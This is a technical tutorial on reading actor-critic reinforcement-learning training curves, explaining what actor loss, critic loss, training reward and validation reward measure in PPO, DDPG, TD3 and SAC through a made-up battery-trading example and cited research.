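# Reading actor-critic training curves: actor loss, critic loss, training reward and validation reward, and what they say about deployed performance

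## How an actor-critic agent learns and where its four curves come from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which returns a number (the reward) after each action, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. Actor-critic methods do this with two neural networks. The policy, or actor, maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The critic, or value function, predicts how much reward the policy will collect from then on.

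People who train actor-critic agents usually watch four curves: actor loss, critic loss, rolling training reward and validation reward. They want to know how well the agent will perform once deployed. Whether a curve helps with that depends first on which version of the policy produced its data, in which situations, and whether the agent was exploring at the time.

Take an invented example. An agent trades electricity with a battery that holds 1 megawatt-hour. Each hour it can buy, sell or do nothing, at that hour's price. One day of prices is one scenario, an independent setting in which an episode takes place. The battery's owner has 400 days of price records and uses 300 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for a final test. (Every number about the battery below is made up too.)

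### States, returns and values

A state $s$ is a complete description of the environment, and an observation is the part the agent can see. The battery agent sees the hour, the charge and the prices so far, but not future prices. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, warns that $s$ in the literature often stands for what is strictly the observation, as it does in the formulas here. An action $a$ is what the agent does in one step, and the reward $r$ is the money it earns or spends in that hour. An episode is one complete run, here 24 steps. The policy may be deterministic, with one action per state, $a = \mu(s)$, or stochastic, with a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for each action.

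The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. The discounted return from step $t$ shrinks each later reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, €10 earned 23 hours from now counts as about €7.94. OpenAI notes that algorithms often optimize the undiscounted return but use a discount when estimating values. This difference affects how to read the curves, because reward curves normally plot undiscounted sums, while the critic predicts discounted ones.

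Three more quantities build on the return:

- $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the discounted return to expect from state $s$ if the policy makes every choice from there on.
- $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$, whether or not the policy would have picked it.
- $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage, which the course notes in Stanford's *RL Basics* gloss as how much better $a$ is than the policy's average action in that state.

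If selling at 17:00 leads to an average of €70 over the rest of the day, and the policy's usual mixture of choices leads to €60, selling has an advantage of €10. Since $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's own choices, the true advantages in any state average to zero over those choices.

The critic has to learn $V$ and $Q$. The value of a state equals the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and it lets the critic learn by comparing one prediction with another, without waiting for the day to end.

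### One training cycle

*Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuge, 2025) gives code for about the smallest working actor-critic agent. Each round of training has five steps.

1. **Act.** The policy turns the current state into action probabilities, the agent draws an action from them, and the environment returns a reward and the next state $s'$.
2. **Store.** The program saves the transition $(s, a, r, s', d)$, where $d$ is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 otherwise.
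3. **Compute targets.** For each transition the target is $y = r + \gamma(1-d)V(s')$, so after the last hour of the day the target is just the reward.
4. **Update the critic.** The critic loss is the average of $(V(s) - y)^2$. One gradient step moves the predictions towards the targets, which the program treats as constants.
5. **Update the actor.** The actor loss is the average of $-\log \pi(a|s)\,\hat A$, where $\hat A = y - V(s)$ is an estimate of the advantage. Lowering it makes actions with a positive estimate more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

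Fuge also adds a small bonus for randomness (entropy) to the actor's objective to keep the policy from settling on one behavior too early.

The quantity $y - V(s)$ does two jobs here. It is the TD error (TD stands for temporal difference), the gap on one sampled transition between a prediction and the reward plus the discounted next prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose that at 17:00 the critic predicts €60 for the rest of the day. The agent sells for €50, and the critic now predicts €20 for what remains. The target is 50 + 0.99 × 20 = 69.8, so the TD error is +9.8. Learning from this error raises the critic's prediction for that state and makes the actor more likely to sell there.

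That second inference relies on the €20, so if the critic is wrong about the evening, the actor learns the wrong lesson about 17:00. One remedy is to wait for more real rewards before using a prediction. Adding the next hour's discounted TD error gives $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1}$. The prediction one hour ahead cancels, leaving two real rewards, a prediction two hours ahead, and the original $-V(s_t)$. Waiting longer reduces the bias from a bad critic but adds noise, because each further reward depends on more chance events.

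Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends all these waiting times. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, take an exponentially weighted average of the one-step, two-step and longer estimates, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and show that it collapses to

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

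At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate is the single TD error, which has low variance but is biased by the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the discounted return the agent collected minus $V(s_t)$. Critic errors don't bias the policy update in this case, but the variance is high. If the battery's TD error an hour later is −5 and all later ones are zero, $\lambda = 0$ still gives the sale an advantage of 9.8, while $\lambda = 0.97$ gives about 5.0. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was well below the best $\gamma$. They think this is probably because lowering $\lambda$ adds far less bias than lowering $\gamma$ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

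### Two families with different actor losses

The five steps above describe an on-policy method, in which the data for an update must come from the current policy or one very close to it. A2C (advantage actor-critic) works much like this. So does PPO (proximal policy optimization), which the paper *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. One iteration of PPO, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lays it out, collects a batch of transitions with the current policy, estimates advantages with GAE, and then runs an inner loop of gradient steps on both networks. The actor's objective in that loop is

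$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

and the actor loss is its negative. The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much more likely the action has become since the agent collected the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action earns no further credit once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, which removes the incentive to move far from the policy that produced the data.

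PPO discards each batch after the inner loop. With the default settings in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a batch holds 4,000 steps (about 167 battery days) and each network takes up to 80 gradient steps on it. Because it discards batches, PPO makes less use of its data than off-policy algorithms, the best known of which are DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), its successor TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) and SAC (soft actor-critic).

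Off-policy methods keep old transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The buffer in OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* holds a million transitions by default. For the battery that is some 41,700 days of trading, or each of the 300 training days about 139 times over, under policies that range from random to nearly finished. Old data remain usable because the critic here learns $Q(s,a)$ instead of $V(s)$. The stored action is an input to the prediction, so it does not matter which policy chose it. The current policy enters only through the next action in the target:

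$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)\,Q_{\text{targ}}(s', \mu_{\text{targ}}(s'))$$

The subscript marks target networks, copies of the critic and actor whose weights lag behind those of the originals. Without them, the critic's training target would shift every time the critic was updated.

To update the actor, the program takes states from the buffer, computes the current policy's action in each, feeds both to the critic, and adjusts the policy to raise the predicted value. Unlike PPO's update, this one uses no advantage estimate or log-probability of a past action. In DDPG, the actor loss is the average of $-Q(s, \mu(s))$. TD3, introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), keeps this loss but trains two critics, uses the lower of their predictions in the target, and updates the actor once for every two critic updates. SAC uses a stochastic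 policy and rewards it for staying random. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gives the actor loss as the average of $\log \pi(a|s) - Q(s,a)$, with actions drawn afresh from the current policy.

"Actor loss" therefore refers to different quantities in DDPG and PPO, and neither measures how well the policy performs. An actor loss of −60 from DDPG means that the critic predicts, on average, a discounted return of €60 from the states in the buffer. An actor loss of −0.004 from PPO is an average of advantages, often rescaled, weighted by probability ratios, and it can't be read as an amount in euros.

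### Where each curve gets its data

The *Logger* page in the documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a popular open-source library, lists `policy_gradient_loss` and `value_loss` for on-policy runs, and `actor_loss` and `critic_loss` for off-policy runs. Both kinds of run log `ep_rew_mean`, which is the mean return over the last 100 training episodes by default. The validation curve, `eval/mean_reward`, comes from a separate routine that periodically pauses training and runs the current policy.

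The table applies this to the battery agent.

| Curve | Policy behind the data | Scenarios | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor loss, on-policy | The policy at the start of the current iteration | Training days in the latest batch | On: the agent samples its actions |
| Actor loss, off-policy | Many past policies for the states, the current policy for the actions | Training days in the replay buffer | On in the stored data; the new actions carry no added noise in DDPG and TD3, and are random draws in SAC |
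| Critic loss, on-policy | The policy at the start of the current iteration | Training days in the latest batch | On |
| Critic loss, off-policy | Many past policies for the transitions, a recent one for the next action in the target | Training days in the replay buffer | On in the stored data |
| Rolling training reward | Every version of the policy over the last 100 episodes | Training days | On |
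| Validation reward | One frozen policy | The 50 validation days | Usually off |

PPO, A2C and SAC explore by sampling actions from their own action probabilities. DDPG and TD3 have deterministic policies, so they explore by adding random noise to each action during training. For evaluation, Fujimoto and colleagues turned the noise off and averaged the reward over 10 episodes every 5,000 steps. Haarnoja and colleagues ran one episode every 1,000 steps, using SAC's mean action instead of a random sample. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends 5 to 20 episodes per evaluation.

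The "Scenarios" column usually gets too little attention. In both of those 2018 papers, the evaluation episodes come from the same simulated task that the agent trains on, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms. An evaluation routine runs on whatever environment the user gives it. If the battery's owner runs it on the 300 training days, the validation reward curve becomes a less noisy version of the training reward curve and gives no information about new days. The 50 test days aren't on any of the curves, because the owner uses them only once, after all the choices are final.

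*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as including a learned critic. Many language-model runs drop the critic, however, so only the actor loss, training reward and validation reward curves apply to them.

In supervised learning, losses from different points in training are comparable because the data and the right answers stay fixed. If the battery's owner had trained a network to forecast prices, the validation losses after 10 and after 50 passes through the data would compare two networks on the same recorded prices. An actor-critic agent gathers its own data, so the data change as its policy changes. A policy that never finds a profitable trade keeps recording days without one, a vicious circle that Stable-Baselines3 warns about. OpenAI's *Extra Material* makes the same point about the actor loss, whose data depend on the parameters being trained.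 The critic's targets change too, because they contain predictions from the critic itself or from a lagged copy. A critic loss of 4 early in the run and a critic loss of 4 late in the run are therefore averages over different battery states, measured against different targets. Of the four curves, only the validation reward is computed on the same 50 days and in the same way each time.

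## What the actor loss measures

Training uses the gradient of the actor loss, not its value, to update the policy's weights. In on-policy methods the value is almost unrelated to the reward the agent receives, and in off-policy methods it is the critic's average prediction with the sign reversed.

### On-policy: a loss that starts at zero every time

The basic policy-gradient loss, from the last step of the training cycle above, is the batch average of $-\log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t$. The simplest version, which OpenAI gives as tutorial code, replaces $\hat A_t$ with the return of the whole episode. With this version, a better agent can have a higher loss. For example, an action with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, so it adds 13.9 to the batch sum if the battery earned €20 that day and 41.6 if it earned €60.

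PPO replaces the log-probability with $\rho_t$, the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips this ratio. Most implementations also normalise the advantages first, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that the original code does this for each minibatch (the portion of the batch used in one gradient step). Before the first gradient step, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The loss is then minus the average of the normalised advantages, which is zero however well or badly the agent performs.

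Suppose a beginner battery agent has estimated advantages of €5, €3, €1 and −€1 in four sampled hours. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalised values are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. An agent that earns far more, with advantages of €50, €30, €10 and −€10, gets the same four normalised values, and both agents start the update with a loss of zero.

After a few gradient steps, the beginner's four ratios might be 1.1, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.9. The loss is then −0.078, which measures how far this update has shifted probability towards the actions with better estimates. The loss resets to zero when the next batch arrives, so the training curve is a series of short descents, and each logged point is usually an average over one of them.

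Clipping also limits how far the loss can fall in each descent. No action can improve the objective by more than $\epsilon$ times the absolute value of its normalised advantage, and these absolute values average at most 1, so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the loss can't fall below −0.2. Clipping doesn't limit how far the loss can rise, because if an action with a negative advantage becomes 50 times as likely, its term in the loss becomes 50 times as large.

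A PPO policy loss that stays just below zero for the whole run is normal. The sample log in the Stable-Baselines3 documentation shows a policy loss of −0.00398 next to a mean training return of −227, and the documentation says the loss value "does not have much meaning". The same log also lists `loss`, at 0.245, which is the total that the optimiser minimises: the policy loss, plus a weighted critic loss, minus a weighted entropy bonus. Nearly all of this total comes from the critic here, so a fall in `loss` can easily be mistaken for an improvement in the actor.

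Skipping the normalisation doesn't make the actor loss much more informative. True advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices, so a non-zero starting loss reflects sampling noise or a critic whose predictions are too low or too high overall.

Researchers disagree about whether to normalise advantages at all. ICLR Blog Track cites a large earlier study that found per-minibatch normalisation made little difference to performance. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) call normalisation "fundamentally problematic". As a policy approaches the best it can do, its advantages should shrink and its updates fade out, but dividing by a tiny standard deviation scales the remaining noise back up to full size. Subtracting the mean can also turn a positive advantage negative, as happened to the beginner's €1 above. Qi, Zhou and Lee trained a 1.5-billion-parameter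 language model on 1,460 mathematics problems, few enough that it should learn to solve nearly all of them. Removing normalisation left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on a separate competition exam. This was one small experiment with deliberate overfitting, but the normalised advantages also grew when they restored normalisation in a run on about 40,300 problems.

In one case it is possible to write down the function that the on-policy gradient really climbs. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method for language models that does without a critic, samples several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Let rewards be pass or fail, and let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the expected gradient is

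$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives this and distinguishes it from the PPO-style objective that GRPO programs compute. If $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a run, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rises from 0.64 to 2.50, but the computed loss still starts every batch at zero.

### Why a lower loss can go with a worse policy

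For a single sampled action with an advantage of −1, the basic loss is $-\log\pi(a) \times (-1) = \log\pi(a)$. The loss is −0.69 at a probability of 0.5, −4.61 at 0.01 and −9.21 at 0.0001, and it goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero.

When an update lowers an action's probability, the effect on the return depends on which other actions become more likely. Suppose that at 17:00 the battery agent sells with probability ½, waits with probability ¼ and buys with probability ¼. Selling leads to an average of €59 over the rest of the day, waiting to €72 and buying to €50. The state's value is €60, so selling has an advantage of −€1. If all of selling's probability moves to waiting, the value rises to €66.50. If it all moves to buying, the value falls to €55.50. The loss is the same in both cases because it includes only the probability of the action the agent sampled, which here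 is selling.

OpenAI's tutorial concludes that "the loss function means nothing." The loss is guaranteed to have the right gradient only at the current weights, with data that the current policy has just collected. After one step, that guarantee is gone. Continuing to minimise the loss on the same batch can send it to minus infinity while performance collapses, and OpenAI warns that this is what usually happens.

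PPO's clipping is meant to prevent this. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped loss for an action with an advantage of −1 starts at 1, falls to 0.8 as the action becomes less likely, and then stays flat. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compares the objective with and without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds each. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with the same $\epsilon$ averaged 0.82. The objective with no clipping or other penalty averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy, because of a very bad result on one task.

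The actor loss curve doesn't measure performance, but lowering the loss does raise the expected return if the data is fresh, the gradient is accurate and the step is small enough. The size of the gain isn't fixed. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only if the agent gets ten actions in a row right. Raising the probability of each right action from 0.2 to 0.3 is a big change to the policy, but it raises the chance of success only from about one in ten million to six in a million. The reward curve stays flat even though training is working. Later in the same run, going from 0.90 to 0.95 per action raises the success rate from 35% to 60%.

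### Off-policy: the critic's prediction with a minus sign

The actor loss in DDPG and TD3 is the average of $-Q(s,\mu(s))$ over states from the replay buffer, so it has the same units as the reward. If the critic is accurate, a falling loss means that the policy's expected return from those states is rising.

The level of the actor loss also depends on things other than the policy. If the battery's owner records rewards in cents instead of euros, a loss of −60 becomes −6,000. Some programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread, so the unit changes during the run. The same behaviour also gives different losses in runs with different discount factors. A policy that earns a steady €2.50 an hour makes €60 a day, but its discounted return from midnight is €53.60 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and €23.00 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Finally, the buffer holds states from every hour of the day, so the average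 state in this example has about half the day left. Even with no discounting and a perfect critic, the loss would be around −31 rather than −60.

The actor loss can also rise while the agent learns. When most rewards are penalties, the critic's predictions typically start near zero, and the actor loss rises as the critic learns how negative the returns are.

SAC's loss also contains the randomness term, here with an explicit weight $\alpha$:

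$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward each unit of entropy adds. The objective in the documentation of DI-engine, an open-source library, adds $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step, so $Q$ here includes future entropy bonuses as well as money. Many implementations adjust $\alpha$ during training, and this can move the SAC actor loss. It therefore helps to plot $\alpha$ beside the loss. Stable-Baselines3 logs it as `ent_coef`.

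All of this assumes that the critic's predictions are accurate. The actor loss also falls when those predictions inflate, even if nothing improves. The gradient depends on the critic's accuracy too. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a gradient taken through a learned $Q$ is a biased estimate of the true one.

### How well the gradient points towards higher reward

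If the loss matters only for its gradient, we need to know how accurate that gradient is. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues published the best-known measurements in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), which studied PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization) on simulated walking and running robots. At several points in training, they froze the policy and estimated the gradient from about 2,000 steps of data, as standard implementations did. They compared this estimate with a reference gradient from ten million steps, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

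The 2,000-step estimates had low cosine similarity to the reference. The similarity fell on harder tasks and later in training, and was sometimes zero or negative. The agents still kept improving, which is plausible because even a small positive cosine can be a useful signal in a large network. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 weights typically have a cosine of only about 0.01 in magnitude.

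Ilyas and colleagues also mapped how the surrogate objective (the function that PPO or TRPO maximises during an update) and the true reward change as the weights move along the update direction. Early in training the two maps roughly agreed. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more data TRPO's surrogate matched the reward much better, but PPO's still didn't. (The same paper found that critics fit their training targets well without fitting the true values.)

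An exact identity helps explain why the maps can separate. The gain from switching from an old policy to a new one is

$$V^{\text{new}} - V^{\text{old}} = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[A^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The average is over states that the new policy visits, but PPO's batch contains states that the old policy visited. If an update makes the battery sell at noon, the battery will often be empty at 17:00, and the batch may contain few such states. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) uses a version of this identity to bound the gap between PPO's gradient and the true gradient.

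Later work has mostly confirmed the 2018 results and made them more precise. Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, varied the weights of PPO agents along two random directions and measured loss and reward with 200,000 samples at each point of a 31 × 31 grid. The two surfaces looked very different. This is weaker evidence than the 2018 maps, because the surrogate loss is only supposed to match the reward close to the current policy, and training would not move the weights in a random direction.

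Schneider and colleagues compared gradients estimated from 64 samples, PPO's default in Stable-Baselines3, with a reference estimated from ten million samples, at 20 checkpoints. The actor's gradients were much less accurate than the critic's. But gradient accuracy can't be used to rank agents, because on a reaching task the agents that learned best had less accurate gradients than the others. They suggest that accuracy affects learning and learning also affects accuracy, since the surface flattens near an optimum and small errors then change the gradient's direction more. When they raised the batch to 100,000 samples, agents using two of three ways of controlling the arm learned faster and ended up better, while those using the third still did badly.

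*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) found that gradients in PPO and SAC lie largely within a small set of directions. The number of directions was about 2% of the number of weights for PPO and 0.14% for SAC's actor. After 400,000 steps, the set still overlapped considerably with the earlier one, and noise from using few samples pushed gradients out of it only slightly. This might be partly why poor gradient estimates are good enough to learn from.

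The most useful of the later studies is the newest. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, built reference gradients from about two million complete episodes and found that one formula predicts the expected cosine at every batch size they tried:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of episodes in the batch. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much single-episode gradients vary relative to their average, and $c$ is the cosine for an infinitely large batch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the median error of the prediction was 0.003.

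GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes. At a noise scale of 4,032, with no bias ($c = 1$), the formula gives a cosine of about 0.125 for a batch of 64 episodes. Reaching 0.71 takes 4,096 episodes. The 2018 result therefore seems unsurprising, since 2,000 steps can be as few as two long episodes and, as Ilyas and colleagues noted, the number of complete episodes in a batch shrinks during training.

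A critic often reduces the noise, but it can also lower $c$. In HalfCheetah, every version of PPO had a lower $c$ than GRPO. The more PPO relied on the critic's predictions in place of real rewards, the more $c$ fell during training, and extra data cannot correct this drop.

Gradient estimates are also noisy outside robotics. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) compared gradient estimates in 10,080 settings of queueing policies. Differentiating through the simulator on a single run consistently gave an estimate closer in direction to the true gradient than the standard log-probability method gave with 1,000 runs. For language models, *GradAlign* (2026) computed cosine similarities between the gradients of training and validation problems twice, with different seeds. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.30 with 32 sampled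 answers per problem, and 0.79 with 512.

### What the curve can still reveal, and what to plot beside it

The actor loss is still worth logging, mainly for catching faults. On PPO's first minibatch after collecting data, every probability ratio must be 1 and, if advantages are normalised per minibatch, the loss must be zero. An ICLR Blog Track post recommends checking the ratios at this point. A ratio other than 1 means that the program has failed to reconstruct the probabilities with which the agent acted.

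A large positive PPO loss is also a warning, since clipping doesn't limit how high the loss can go. For off-policy methods, the loss can be compared with the highest return possible in the task. If no day on record could have earned the battery more than €200, an actor loss of −5,000 can't be a sensible prediction. The actor's gradient norm, which RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists among the quantities logged at every actor update, often helps locate a blow-up.

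A PPO loss of exactly zero throughout training may mean that the weights aren't changing, perhaps because the learning rate is zero. But a correct program also logs zero if it normalises advantages and takes only one gradient step per batch, because the ratios are always 1 when the loss is computed. Three other quantities help to distinguish these cases, and are much more informative about a PPO update than the loss is.

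**Entropy**, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, measures how random the policy's choices are. With three actions, equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.10. The 17:00 policy above (½, ¼, ¼) has an entropy of 1.04, and a policy that picks one action 98% of the time and splits the rest evenly has 0.11. Entropy normally falls as PPO trains. OpenAI cautions that this can trap the policy in a local optimum, so an early drop towards zero while reward is still poor suggests that the agent has stopped exploring too soon. Stable-Baselines3 logs the *negative* of the entropy as `entropy_loss`, so that curve rises as the policy becomes less random. With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, and only its trend is easy to interpret.

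**KL divergence** measures how far an update has moved the policy:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}$$

If the 17:00 policy moves from (½, ¼, ¼) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the ratios are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8, at the edges of the clipping range, and the KL divergence is 0.020. That value is common in practice. In the PPO paper's plot of a first update on a hopping robot, the clipped objective peaks at a divergence of about 0.02. An ICLR Blog Track post reports that values were generally below 0.02 and that much higher ones are likely a sign of a bug.

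Clipping alone doesn't keep the new policy close to the old one. A clipped action stops contributing to the gradient, but the other actions in the batch still change the weights they all share. OpenAI's implementation therefore stops updating the actor once the average divergence between the two policies passes a threshold, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises tracking the divergence to catch destructive changes that clipping doesn't prevent.

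*Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) gives direct evidence that distance matters. In one test setting, the cosine between PPO's gradient and the true one fell from 1.000 to 0.951 as the divergence grew. In another, the cosine was 0.20 at an average divergence of about 0.33. Correcting for the mismatch in the first setting kept the cosine at 1.000 but multiplied the variance by 2.7.

Programs estimate the divergence from sampled actions. The simplest estimator, the average of $-\log\rho$, can be negative by chance. An ICLR Blog Track post describes a steadier alternative, the average of $(\rho - 1) - \log\rho$, which is never negative.

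**Clip fraction** is the share of samples whose ratio left the clipping range. A tutorial by walkinglabs gives 5% to 15% as the normal range and describes a sustained level above 30% as too aggressive. These rules of thumb depend on $\epsilon$ and on the number of gradient steps per batch. With many steps per batch, a clip fraction and a KL divergence that both stay at zero are better evidence of a stuck actor than anything in the loss. With a single step per batch, the KL divergence is useful only if it is measured after the step.

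In the Stable-Baselines3 sample log, the KL divergence is 0.038 and the clip fraction is 24%. Both are on the high side, so the policy is changing quickly, but the policy loss of −0.00398 gives no sign of this.

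## What the critic loss measures

Most people want the critic loss curve to show the value error, the gap between the critic's predictions and the average return the policy would actually collect. Nobody can plot this error directly, because that requires knowing the true expected return. The critic loss is usually not a fair substitute, because its targets are estimates that include the critic's own predictions, not true values.

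### Why the loss can rise while the agent improves

When the policy changes, the true values change too, but the targets catch up only gradually. Suppose that at 17:00 the battery's critic correctly predicts €60 for the rest of the day. The agent then learns to sell its last charge at 20:00, when prices peak, instead of at 22:00, and the true value at 17:00 rises to €75. The prediction is now €15 too low, although the critic hasn't changed. With one-step targets, the loss at 17:00 doesn't reflect this error at first, because the target uses the prediction for 18:00, which is also out of date. The correction starts at 20:00, where the target includes the actual reward from the higher price, and moves back one hour at a time.

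The critic loss also grows with the size of the returns. If the critic's predictions are always 10% off, the squared error is 1 for a return of 10 and 100 for a return of 100. A tenfold increase in the agent's returns therefore makes the critic loss a hundred times higher, even though the critic's relative accuracy hasn't changed.

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, report that TD error typically increases as an agent makes progress and meets higher rewards. They warn that picking the agent with the lowest TD error from several trained separately would tend to select the one that had learned least.

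Chance adds to the loss as well. For a given state and action, the expected squared gap between the prediction and a target $y$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right] = \left(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}[y]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(y)$$

The first part is the squared Bellman error, which better predictions can reduce. The second is the variance of the target, which remains however accurate $Q(s,a)$ is. Suppose the next price is equally likely to raise or lower the critic's prediction for the next hour by €10. Even a perfect critic then has a loss of about 98 in the current hour. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this split for agents that always take the action with the highest predicted value.

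A critic loss near zero can be a bad sign for the same reasons. A battery agent that never trades earns nothing every day, so a critic that always predicts zero has zero loss. When the agent starts trading, its returns get larger and less certain, and the loss goes up.

How closely the loss relates to the value error depends on the targets. If each target is the full discounted return that the agent went on to collect, the expected loss is the squared value error plus the variance of the return, which can be large. If each target is one reward plus a prediction, the loss contains the Bellman error instead of the value error. PPO with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 falls between these two cases.

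### Bellman error against value error

A small Bellman error means that the critic's predictions are consistent with one another. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto et al., 2022) examines whether a small error also means that the predictions are accurate.

Write the value error as $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$, and the Bellman error as

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\right]$$

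This has the opposite sign from the TD error as defined earlier, but squaring removes the difference. Now substitute $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$ in both places. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma Q^\pi(s',a')]$, so they cancel along with the reward. What remains is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

The Bellman error is the value error minus the discounted value error one step later, so errors that persist from one step to the next nearly cancel out. If the battery's critic is €10 too high at both 17:00 and 18:00, the Bellman error at 17:00 is 10 − 9.90 = €0.10. If a second critic is €10 too high at 17:00 and €10 too low at 18:00, the Bellman error is 10 + 9.90 = €19.90. Both critics are off by €10 in both hours, but the second critic's loss at 17:00, which is the squared Bellman error, is about 40,000 times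 as large.

Fujimoto and colleagues give a more extreme example with a discount of 0.99. One critic is 100 too high everywhere, so its Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. Another critic is off by 1 everywhere, too high or too low at random. Its errors at the next step average out to zero, so its Bellman error also has a size of 1. The two critics have Bellman errors of the same size, although the first critic's value error is 100 times larger. More generally, at this discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 on the policy's own data can go with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

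The example of a constant offset of 100 only works if the task never ends. The battery's day has a last hour, whose target is just the reward, so the offset would appear in full in that hour's Bellman error. Small errors can still add up before then. Applying the identity repeatedly shows that the value error in a state is the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors from that state to the end of the episode. If the Bellman error is €1 in every hour, always in the same direction, the value error at midnight is about €21.

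All of this assumes that the critic's errors are averaged over every situation the policy can reach. Real data have gaps, so the Bellman error can be zero while the critic is wrong. Suppose the buffer holds a transition in which the battery sells for €50 at 17:00, and the current policy would then take an action at 18:00 that no past policy tried in that state. The true value of that action is zero, but the critic predicts €100. If the critic also predicts €149 for the sale at 17:00, the target is 50 + 0.99 × 100 = 149 and the Bellman error is zero, although the correct prediction for the sale is €50. The buffer has no transition with the 18:00 action, so no training error corrects the €100. This is worse than a random mistake because the actor tends to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates.

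Fujimoto and colleagues then tested how often such problems occur with ordinary algorithms, using five robots in the simulator MuJoCo. For each robot, they took the deterministic policy from a fully trained TD3 agent and trained critics to predict its returns. They collected most of the datasets with noisy copies of this policy. At noise level 0.5, for example, the copy chose a random action half the time and also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to actions that range from −1 to 1. Because the simulator and the policy are deterministic, there is no target variance, and the TD error equals the Bellman error. They estimated the true values by running the policy and divided each value error by the average true value.

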